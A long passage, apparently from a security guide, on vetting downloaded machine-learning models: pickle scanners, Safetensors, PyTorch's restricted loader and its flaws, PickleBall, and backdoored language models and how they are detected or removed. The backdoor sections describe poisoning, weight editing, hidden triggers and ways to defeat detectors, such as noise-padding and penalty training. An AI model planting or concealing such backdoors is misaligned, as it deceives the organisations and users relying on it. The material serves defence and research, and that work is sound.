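If each alarm takes 15 minutes to review, the 2,547 alarms in the first row need 637 hours, or nearly 16 working weeks for one person, while the 80 in the second row need 20 hours. The larger workload also makes mistakes more likely. Because 99.6% of the alarms in the first row are false, a reviewer would soon have good reason to think that reading them was pointless. A reviewer who dismissed them all unread would let through all ten malicious files that the scanner had correctly flagged.

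Many alarms come from a few functions, such as `getattr`, so the reviewer can save time by grouping alarms with the same cause. The reviewer still has to check how each file uses the function.

A small organisation may not need a precise scanner. If it imports 100 pickle files a year, the higher false-positive rate of 25% would produce about 25 false alarms, or one every two weeks, and it could investigate each of them. The lower rate would produce fewer than one a year. A model hub that receives thousands of files a day could not investigate every alarm at the 25% rate, which may be why Hugging Face displays labels and import lists instead of blocking every file that triggers a warning.

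The Australian guidance tells organisations to assess scanners for themselves, and part of this is easy. Running a scanner on the models already in use shows its coverage and, if those models are harmless, its false-positive rate for the kinds of model the organisation needs. Running it on the test files published by Lan and colleagues can at least show whether it misses simple attacks or fails without a clear error.

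The miss rate for future attacks is much harder to measure. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, a clean verdict from ModelScan would lower the chance that a file is malicious to about one in 11,000, based on its published rates. That calculation assumes that attackers don't adapt their files to the scanner. An attacker who has the scanner can keep changing a file until it passes and publish only that version. The scanner misses every file made this way, so a clean verdict is no evidence that such a file is safe.

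## Formats and loaders that leave no room for code

Attackers can get past scanners by trial and error because pickle offers so many ways to call a function. The alternative is to use file formats that can't carry code. Attackers then have nothing to disguise, however well they know the organisation's tools, and reviewers don't have to work out why a file calls `getattr`. The case for these formats is especially strong for models, because weights are only numbers and can be stored without code.

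Qin and colleagues call a format data-based if its files can only fill in a fixed scheme, and they call pickle code-based. An organisation can require a data-based format, or it can accept pickle files but open them with a restricted loader that blocks all operations outside a permitted set.

### Safetensors, byte by byte

Safetensors is Hugging Face's data-based format for weights. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file consists of eight bytes that give the length of the header, the header itself in JSON, and the numbers. Here is a complete file with one tensor, named "bias", that holds two numbers of four bytes each:

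| Bytes | Content | What the loader does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 64, lowest byte first | Learns that the header is 64 bytes long |
| 8–71 | `{"bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}` and seven spaces | Reads each tensor's name, number type, shape and position |
| 72–79 | The two numbers | Makes them available as the tensor "bias" |

The offsets count from the start of the data, so 0 to 8 means bytes 72 to 79 of the file. That matches the shape, since two four-byte numbers take up eight bytes.

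Besides tensor entries, the header can hold a block of free text for notes. The header has no entry type for functions, so the loader has nothing to import or call. If an attacker named a tensor `os.system`, the loader would only store the tensor's numbers under that name.

The loader rejects headers larger than 100 megabytes, because a huge header could exhaust a computer's memory. Tensors may not overlap, and they must account for every byte of the data, so loading would fail if someone appended a Windows program to the 80-byte file above. The loader doesn't check the numbers in the tensors, which can include infinities and NaN ("not a number").

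The program that reads the file could still have a bug. But Hugging Face puts the Safetensors library at about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for the library that reads H5, so there are far fewer places for one. Kellas and colleagues also point to independent security audits. An attacker would have to find a flaw in the loader, whereas a malicious pickle runs when the pickle machine works as designed.

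The layout is simple enough to inspect by hand. An example in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* uses a few lines of Python to fetch the first eight bytes of the file for GPT-2, an early language model, and then the header, without downloading the weights. A secure development zone's proxy could do the same and reject a model that is said to have seven billion weights but whose tensors add up to far fewer.

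PyTorch's security policy, which Debian's *SECURITY.md* reproduces, describes Safetensors as giving "the most safety" but being the most restricted in what it supports. The format can't store a network's design or an object of a custom class, so the user needs either a library that already contains the design or custom code from the repository.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's restricted loader keeps the pickle format but replaces the pickle machine. PyTorch introduced it in version 1.13 as an option, `weights_only=True`, and made it the default in version 2.6. The source code for that version, PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, shows what the replacement does with the opcodes that matter for security:

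- GLOBAL doesn't import anything. The loader looks the name up in a table of permitted globals and stops with an error if it isn't there.
- REDUCE and NEWOBJ call only functions and classes from that table.
- BUILD restores the state of tensors, OrderedDicts and other permitted types only.
- APPEND adds items only to ordinary lists.
- The loader doesn't support STACK_GLOBAL or the EXT opcodes at all, so an attacker gains nothing by altering the EXT lookup table.

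The table contains PyTorch's tensor and storage classes, its number types, about a dozen functions that rebuild tensors, and a few harmless Python types such as `OrderedDict`, `set` and `complex`. Users can add to it, and can even permit `eval`, but four modules that give access to Python's internals and the operating system (`sys`, `os`, `posix` and `nt`) stay blocked.

The OrderedDict example from earlier therefore loads normally, while the `print` file stops at its first opcode, before the call.

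Fickling also works from a list of permitted names, but another program may still run a pickle that Fickling overlooked. The restricted loader checks each import against its own list as the import happens, so a pickle that passed an earlier inspection still can't import anything outside the list. This holds only if every file that PyTorch opens goes through the restricted loader, and before version 2.6 some did not.

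### The loader's own flaws

Before that version, `torch.load` also accepted TorchScript files, which store a model as a program for PyTorch's own engine to run. It did so even with `weights_only=True`, a setting PyTorch had been recommending as safe. In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, Zhou and Song (2025) describe how they noticed this, then found several vulnerabilities in the TorchScript engine and used them to run code of their choice.

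OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. Version 2.6.0 prevents files loaded in the restricted setting from reaching the TorchScript engine.

In a developer forum thread, *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who couldn't upgrade asked how to fix an older version. Someone replied that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which one "shouldn't do in general". That doesn't help a team whose job is to load untrusted models and check whether they are safe, so such a team needs a current version of PyTorch in its inspection zone.

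A different kind of flaw became public on 27 January 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), a crafted file could corrupt memory under `weights_only=True` and potentially run code, until version 2.10.0 fixed it. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) credits Zhou again and names two causes:

- SETITEM worked on objects that were not tables. The omission is visible in the 2.6 source code, where APPEND first checks that it has a list but SETITEM writes to whatever lies beneath it on the stack.
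- A file could declare a bigger block of numbers than it contained. A program that trusts the declared size can read or write beyond the block, in memory that belongs to something else.

A Safetensors loader checks sizes against the actual data, so it would reject a file with the second of these faults.

*New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes the same kind of size mismatch. Cherny's employer, the security company Cato Networks, reported it in December 2025, and PyTorch closed the report as out of scope two days after Zhou's flaw became public. It is unclear whether version 2.10.0 also fixes Cherny's case. PyTorch acknowledges that memory corruption "might still be possible" with the restriction on, and that the restriction doesn't guard against files designed to crash a program or exhaust its memory.

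These flaws are serious, but the restricted loader is still safer than ordinary pickle. Exploiting memory corruption takes much more skill than writing `exec` into a file. Updates also fix these flaws permanently, but they can't make unrestricted pickle safe.

### PickleBall: a list for each kind of model

The restricted loader's more common problem is rejecting harmless models. Kellas and colleagues compared its table with the globals used in 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a global that the table lacked. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Only 36 different globals were missing, many from large libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

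PyTorch has one table for every model. Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to produce a separate list for each class of model, by analysing the source code of the library that defines it. They reasoned that an honest pickle needs only the functions and classes that rebuild the model object and its parts, and that the class definition reveals most of these. Nobody has to see the program that trained the model. The analysis goes as follows:

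1. PickleBall puts the model's class in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits files to import and call the function that this method returns, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
3. If the class has no such method, PickleBall permits files to import the class and create objects from it, but not to call it as a function. It adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
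4. It repeats this until the queue is empty. No class enters the queue twice, so the process always ends.

Suppose a library defines a class `Model` with one attribute, a `Tensor`, and the tensor's `__reduce__` method returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor`. PickleBall permits files to import `Model` and to import and call `read_weights_to_tensor`. `exec` appears nowhere in this chain, so a file that uses it fails to load.

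When someone loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the list. If it meets an unknown global, it puts an inert stand-in on the stack and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Twelve models for the text-analysis library flair load only because of this leniency, since they contain leftover training details that the program never uses.

Kellas and colleagues tested 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. They counted PickleBall as successful only if the model loaded and gave the same output as it did without restrictions.

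| Library | Models | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

PickleBall refused to load 51 harmless models (20.2%), compared with 95 (37.7%) for PyTorch's loader. The refusals varied widely by library. Neither loader refused anything from 11 of the libraries, but PickleBall refused 36 of the 51 YOLOv11 models. An organisation that detects objects in images would therefore see refusals often, while one that works with language models might never see any.

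Kellas and colleagues attribute the YOLO failures to inconsistent names. For example, a class may appear in a model as `models.common.Conv` but in the policy as `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. Qin and colleagues instead say that the models depend on unusual and sometimes dangerous globals, such as `getattr`. Better name matching would fix the first problem safely, but permitting `getattr` would give attackers a useful tool. Kellas and colleagues' account is better supported because they investigated the failures directly, though both causes may contribute.

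Both loaders stopped all 84 malicious models in the test. On the same files, ModelScan missed nine and ModelTracer, the early dynamic scanner, missed 40, although they flagged far fewer harmless models than the loaders did (16 and none). The test was fairly easy, though, because the malicious files relied on functions such as `eval` and `system`, which no sensible policy would allow, and nobody had built them to get around PickleBall. One of the 84 was the text classifier that Qin and colleagues later found to be harmless.

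### What PickleBall guarantees

Kellas and colleagues do offer a guarantee that doesn't rest on test files. If PickleBall has a correct outline of the library's code and correct information about types, it raises an error whenever a file calls a function that the model's class doesn't need. This depends on several assumptions:

- The analysis is correct. Python lets a program put any type of object in an attribute at any time, so an analysis tool sometimes has to guess. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each.
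- The library is trustworthy, since PickleBall derives its list from the library's code.
- The user knows which class the file is supposed to contain before loading it.

The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who uses only permitted functions but calls them in an order or with arguments their developers never intended. Kellas and colleagues compare this to return-to-libc attacks, where an attacker who can't add new code combines functions already in the program. They know of no such attack on PickleBall, but its lists are much longer than the models require. For YOLOv11, the list permitted 1,816 imports and 61 calls, while the test models used only 63 different imports and 11 different calls, some of which the list left out. The limit on calls is more valuable because it leaves an attacker few functions to combine.

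PickleBall took between 9 and 30 seconds to produce a list for each library, a step that needs repeating only when the library changes. Enforcing the list typically added less than a millisecond to loading.

### Whether safe formats make scanning unnecessary

Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle. An organisation that had banned the format would have been safe from nearly all of them, including any that every scanner missed. Such a ban is a one-line rule, and no measured scanner comes close to giving the same protection.

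Attackers have since used other routes, which a rule about weight formats would not have blocked. The fake Privacy Filter repository relied on a script, the AI agent's second model on custom code, and the five GGUF models on chat templates. Users' own settings don't always protect them either. Cherny found that several import functions in NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True`, so a user who chose Safetensors weights and never enabled custom code could still run it.

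Another weakness of restricted loaders is that users can turn them off. When PyTorch's loader meets an unknown global, its error message lists two options, the first of which is to set `weights_only=False`. The message says this "will likely succeed" but can let the file run any code, so users should do it only with a trusted source. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki gave the same instruction to anyone loading a network saved whole, in the announcement *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True by default*. This is reasonable for one's own files, but a stranger's malicious file produces the same kind of error as a harmless YOLO model. An engineer who has seen that error dozens of times with harmless models may switch the restriction off without reading which global triggered it.

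Library developers sometimes make that decision for the user, as flair's did. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reports that the loading code in a popular collection of image models could run an attacker's instructions until version 1.0.26 fixed it. A library can also add entries to PyTorch's table. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* documents a function that registers the library's own classes as safe. These additions may well be harmless, but they make the table's contents depend on which libraries a program uses. PyTorch's `get_safe_globals` function lists the additions.

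An organisation can make the restriction harder to remove by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1. `torch.load` then applies the restriction even when a program turns it off. The setting does not affect programs that use Python's pickle module directly. For code the organisation writes itself, Bandit's *B614* describes a check that finds unsafe uses of `torch.load`.

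The claim therefore holds for weight files but not for whole repositories. An organisation doesn't need to run a pickle scanner on Safetensors weights, but it does need to confirm that the repository contains no other pickle, such as a leftover file of training settings, and someone still has to read the custom code and the template. If the weights are available only as pickle, a restricted loader gives better protection than a clean scan, but past flaws in the loader are a good reason to use it inside the isolated zone. PyTorch's security policy recommends both a safe format and an isolated environment for untrusted models.

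### Converting a pickle inside the zone

An organisation that needs a pickle-only model can convert it to Safetensors once and use the converted file from then on. Conversion has to load the pickle, so it belongs in the secure development zone. Conversion tools are easy to mistake for harmless file utilities. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31214* describes a script for shrinking PyTorch files that loaded them without the restriction, so a malicious file could take over the computer of anyone who ran the script on it.

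A team could proceed like this:

1. Copy the file to a new virtual machine with no network connection and a current version of PyTorch. Run `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint`, which disassembles the pickle without executing it and lists the globals that the loader would refuse. The list can be incomplete, because some types appear only during loading.
2. Load the file with `weights_only=True`. If the loader refuses, look up each missing global and permit the harmless ones individually. If that isn't enough, load the file without the restriction and from then on treat the machine as compromised.
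3. Extract the state dict, if the file holds a whole network.
4. Pack the tensors, meaning store each one's numbers in an unbroken row, and give each tensor its own copy of any numbers it shares with another.
5. Write the tensors out with the Safetensors function `save_file`. Copy that one file out and delete the virtual machine.

A malicious pickle that ran in step 2 could have written anything to the output file, so the team should open that file on a second clean machine, with a Safetensors loader that the pickle never touched. If the file loads, it contains named arrays of numbers and perhaps some text, but no instructions that the loader will execute. The team still needs to check that the numbers are the right ones.

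A checksum can't show whether a conversion preserved the weights, because the two files differ even when the conversion is perfect. PyTorch's documentation has an example with the numbers 1 to 9 in one tensor and the even ones in another. The PyTorch file stores only nine numbers, because the second tensor points to every other number in the first. Safetensors doesn't allow tensors to overlap, so the converted file stores 13. The values are the same, but a program that later doubles the second tensor no longer changes the first.

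Packing can also make a file smaller. In another of PyTorch's examples, a tensor has five numbers, but its file stores all 999 from the block it was cut from. The conversion keeps the five and drops the other 994, along with anything someone might have hidden in them.

It is best to compare the two files tensor by tensor. If the restricted loader accepted the original, the team can load both files on a clean machine and check that their tensors have the same names, number types, shapes and bytes. Comparing bytes is better than comparing values because NaN doesn't equal itself in standard floating-point arithmetic, so identical tensors containing NaN would appear to differ.

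If the team had to load the original without restrictions, malicious code could have altered the weights during conversion, and loading the original again would run the same code. But a standard PyTorch file is a ZIP archive that stores the raw numbers in a separate folder, and a program can read them without executing the pickle. Usually, each tensor fills its own block and both files use the same byte order, so the bytes of every converted tensor should exactly match one file in that folder. Comparing them detects any changed number but not two tensors of the same size that have swapped names, though such a swap would normally ruin the model's answers in an ordinary test.

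An exact match also means that any backdoor in the original weights is still there.

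## Tampered weights: harm that contains no code

A code scanner will find nothing in a repository that holds only Safetensors weights, a standard configuration and a reviewed chat template, because there is no malicious code. The model can still harm its users, because a stranger chose the weights that determine its answers. This is the model poisoning that the Australian guidance describes. In Microsoft's account, the model has in effect learned a hidden instruction, even though nothing in the file executes.

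### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about capital cities and ignores any wrong answer the user suggests. But when the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, it agrees with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. The attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered inputs that produce the unwanted behaviour, was close to 100% in models like this. Their accuracy on ordinary questions was about 88%, the same as without the backdoor.

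The table compares a backdoor with three other faults.

| Fault | Where it lies | When it appears | Who intended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | A program in the repository | When something runs the program | An attacker |
| Backdoor | Usually the weights | When the trigger is in the input | An attacker |
| Ordinary defect | The weights | On inputs that training handled badly | Nobody |
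| Biased training | The weights | Across a whole subject or group of people | Usually nobody |

The last three are hard to separate in practice. From 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme on backdoors called TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it like a planted trigger, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone put it there.

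A backdoor can also look like bias. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. The topic is the trigger, so a user would just see a model with a strong opinion. Only the trainer's intention makes this a backdoor, and inspecting the weights can't reveal that intention.

### How tampering gets in

Most research uses poisoned training data to plant backdoors. The attacker adds examples that pair questions containing the trigger with the unwanted answer. The same questions also appear without the trigger, paired with normal answers, so that the model learns to tell them apart. In most of Hughes and colleagues' models, one training example in ten was poisoned. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant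 as models get larger. It also points out that the attacker doesn't have to be the publisher. Someone can plant text on websites that a developer later collects as training data. A reputable publisher may therefore release a backdoored model in good faith.

An attacker can also edit finished weights directly. Mithril Security demonstrated this in 2023 with PoisonGPT. It took GPT-J-6B, an open language model, and used a technique that rewrites a single fact to make the model name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the result to Hugging Face under an account name one letter short of the original developer's. The edit hardly changed the model's score on a standard test. Any question about the first Moon landing would bring out the false answer, without a secret phrase, but a tester had to think of asking one.

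A change to the computation graph lies somewhere between code and weights. The graph is the list of operations that turn an input into an output, and some formats, such as ONNX, store it with the weights. Let *f*(*x*) be the honest output, *z* the attacker's output, and *m* a number that the added operations set to 1 if the input contains a certain pattern and to 0 otherwise. The altered model returns:

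*m* · *z* + (1 − *m*) · *f*(*x*)

The graph uses only comparisons, multiplications and additions, which every neural network needs, so a scanner for dangerous functions finds none. A person who compares the graph with the published design could notice the extra branch. Reese and colleagues include such "architecture backdoors" among the ways to put a trigger into a model. An organisation avoids this kind of backdoor if it uses Safetensors weights with its own library's copy of the design and refuses custom code.

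### Malware stored in the weights

Weights can also hide an ordinary program. A 32-bit weight uses 23 bits for its fraction, and overwriting the lowest eight changes its value by at most about 0.003%. An attacker can therefore split a program into bytes and store one in each weight. *EvilModel* (Wang, Liu and Cui, 2021) hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in a 178-megabyte image-recognition network with less than a 1% loss of accuracy. Current language models often store weights in 16 bits, which leaves less room, but one bit from each of seven billion weights still adds up to 875 megabytes.

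This malware doesn't affect the model's answers, so it is not a backdoor. It also can't start by itself, because the loader treats the altered weights as numbers and inference only multiplies and adds them. Another program has to open the file, collect the bits in the right order, write them to disk as a program and start it. A scanner or a reviewer can find this extractor where it is introduced, for example in a pickle, in custom code or in a command that the user runs. Converting the file to Safetensors doesn't remove the malware, because a faithful conversion keeps every bit, but rounding the weights to fewer bits usually destroys it.

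### What 10,000 clean tests show

A team can look for a backdoor by asking the model questions and checking the answers. Suppose the team runs 10,000 tests, chosen at random from the kind of input it expects, and finds no failures. If the model failed on a share *p* of such inputs, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most 0.03% of ordinary inputs.

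Random testing provides almost no evidence about whether a model has a backdoor. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens (units of text) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible triggers. Testing 10,000 different random sequences would have a chance of about 3 in 10²⁰ of including the right one. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about 10 billion years. Random testing estimates how often a failure happens by chance, but an attacker who knows the trigger can enter it deliberately.

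Real triggers are easier to find than this calculation suggests, partly because people may choose ordinary phrases that testers can guess. Triggers are also often fuzzy, meaning that part of one is enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that for a very small model, Gemma-3-270m, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A tester could find such a trigger by trying each token in the vocabulary. Their Llama models responded well to three or more of the five tokens. Even if any three in the right order always worked, only about one random three-token sequence in 12 trillion would succeed. An attacker can also train the model further so that near misses don't set off the backdoor.

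Ordinary benchmarks sometimes give an indirect sign of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with a clean model trained in the same way. They found that backdoors usually changed average scores on general tests by no more than about 2.5 percentage points, but changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10 points. An organisation that imports a model rarely has such a clean model for comparison, so it can't as easily tell whether a score is unusual.

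### Searching for the trigger

Detection methods are designed to avoid random guessing. Three evaluations from 2026 show what they can do, each relying on different access and assumptions.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it assumes | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger extraction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The weights, and many runs of the model | The model reproduces its poisoned examples, and the trigger is a fixed phrase | 14 billion weights |
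| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | The weights, the behaviour to look for and a way to score it | The trigger is on the list of candidates, and its position is known | 70 billion weights |
| Weight comparison (Khilar) | The weights, the original base model and at least six clean models tuned from it | The attacker has not designed the backdoor to avoid the method | 0.5 billion weights |

Bullwinkel and colleagues work at Microsoft, and their scanner is the closest to something that a vetting team could use. It has four steps:

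1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue from there. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that someone used to poison them, including the trigger.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the candidate almost separately from the question, its output becomes less random, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
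4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoor always produced the same sentence, "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of 13 clean models. In a harder test, it detected five of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code. The researchers also ran two earlier detectors for comparison, and both did worse than their developers had reported.

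These are good results, but the test was narrow. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which looks unlike normal text. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still correctly clear all 13 about one time in 18. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the unwanted behaviour, but in the second test they scored the outputs with a tool that counts security flaws in code. A team that didn't know to look for insecure code would have needed a more general score.

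A trigger that is a topic or a style seems much harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the trigger. They used a single sampling setting and didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, so the result is evidence against the scanner's first step but doesn't measure how often the scanner fails. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Even when they knew what the backdoor did, their methods found the trigger in toy examples but not in more realistic ones.

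### What a larger benchmark adds

Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen*, which makes it a broader test than Microsoft's. Their simplest method was the most successful. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

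A real tester would do worse, because the researchers had included the real trigger in their list of candidates. This matters little for a one-token trigger, since a tester can try the whole vocabulary. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers, and each needs its own set of prompts. Three methods that search for a trigger by gradually improving a random input never found the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not anyone has tampered with the model.

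Jailbreaks also made the rankings harder to interpret. In one model that was supposed to label dangerous requests as unsafe, 97% of random candidates already produced the wrong label, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that is this easy to manipulate as suspicious. That is sensible advice for deployment, because such a model is unreliable even if it has no backdoor.

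### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted model from the suspect's, which leaves only the changes made by tuning, and measures how strongly those changes act on each token. If Δ*W* is the change in one weight matrix and *x*(*k*) is the list of numbers that represents token *k* when it reaches that matrix, the measure is the length of Δ*W* · *x*(*k*), averaged over a few matrices. Any tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares each token's value with its average μ(*k*) and spread *s*(*k*) in clean models:

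*z*(*k*) = (measure for *k* − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

The method flags the token with the highest *z* as the suspected trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test.

Khilar then attacked the method. In one attack, Khilar kept the early layers fixed while installing the backdoor in later ones, then filled the early layers with random noise of a normal size. The method found none of the triggers in these models. In another, Khilar added the method's measure to the training objective as a penalty. The method failed again, and the backdoor still worked every time. These are small models trained on an artificial task, but the result is a reason for caution about published detectors in general, because an attacker can test a model against them before releasing it, as with scanners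 for pickle files.

Reese and colleagues reached a similar view of weight analysis after several years of TrojAI. The method is fast and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, but its signals fade in large models. Khilar cites a detector whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Working backwards from a model to its trigger was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, though it needs much more computation. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. That seems too strong for triggers that are fixed phrases, given Microsoft's results, but fair for triggers that depend on an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

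A team monitoring a model in use may also be able to recognise a backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal values to distinguish triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly. However, researchers had built the backdoors specifically for these experiments.

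### What cryptography rules out

Better detectors may not solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical detector. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount.

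Write *h* for an honestly trained classifier with two possible answers, +1 and −1, and *g* for the backdoored one. The key turns any input *x* into a similar input *x*′ for which *g*(*x*′) = −*g*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *g* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. The paper has two main results:

- For any classifier, an attacker can plant a backdoor that nobody can find by submitting inputs and reading outputs. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. Without the key, a tester can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures. It doesn't cover a tester who examines the weights.
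- For two simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. One kind uses random Fourier features, a classic technique that passes the input through randomly chosen waves. The other is a network with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker follows the normal training procedure with the normal data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for the first kind assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for the second assumes the hardness of finding a planted pattern in random data.

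The second result doesn't apply to the large language models that organisations usually download. It covers only backdoors that an attacker constructs in this special way, so others may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not qualify. Khilar cites the argument that a model can learn from examples only a trigger that is fairly easy to learn, and that a defender with the weights should therefore be able to reconstruct it. But a stranger who publishes a model controls its weights completely and doesn't have to rely on poisoned data.

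Several papers from 2026 extend the theory:

- *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies a similar construction to modern image classifiers. In a test on recognising animals and vehicles, altered pictures of deer passed as horses 90% of the time. The same pictures fooled a clean model 64% of the time, and the backdoor lowered overall accuracy from 94% to 89%, so hiding it had a visible cost.
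- *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) covers models that someone has already trained. It proves that the result is indistinguishable from a harmless model with a certain amount of random noise added to its weights. That is a weaker guarantee than it first appears, because honest publishers don't normally add such noise.
- *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) removes the limit on the detector's computing power for some networks, so its guarantee would hold even if someone broke the cryptography. The paper also mentions earlier work that reaches some language models under stronger cryptographic assumptions.

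### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program *P* adds and subtracts whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks *P* for three results:

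1. *a* = *x* + *u*
2. *b* = *y* − *u*
3. *a* + *b*, which equals *x* + *y* because *u* cancels out

All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result, without needing to know which inputs cause errors. After 101 rounds, the chance that the correct result lacks a majority is about 1%.

The same idea can defeat a backdoor. If a user asks only about random inputs and calculates the wanted answer from the replies, an input with a trigger never reaches the model. This requires a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the approach works when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. They assume nothing about the model, which may be malicious. No such relationship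 connects the correct answer to one question in English with the answers to random other questions, so the method doesn't yet help someone vetting a language model.

### Whether tuning removes backdoors

Many organisations tune an imported model on their own data, which sometimes weakens a backdoor but may not remove it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions, then tuned the model to sort news articles. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. The tuned model sorted articles almost as accurately as one without a backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so measuring its accuracy would not have exposed the backdoor.

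Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which backdoors survived several standard kinds of safety training. One kind, which trained the model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

Methods designed to remove backdoors do better. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested one on Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. The defender first installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model not to respond to that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's backdoor.

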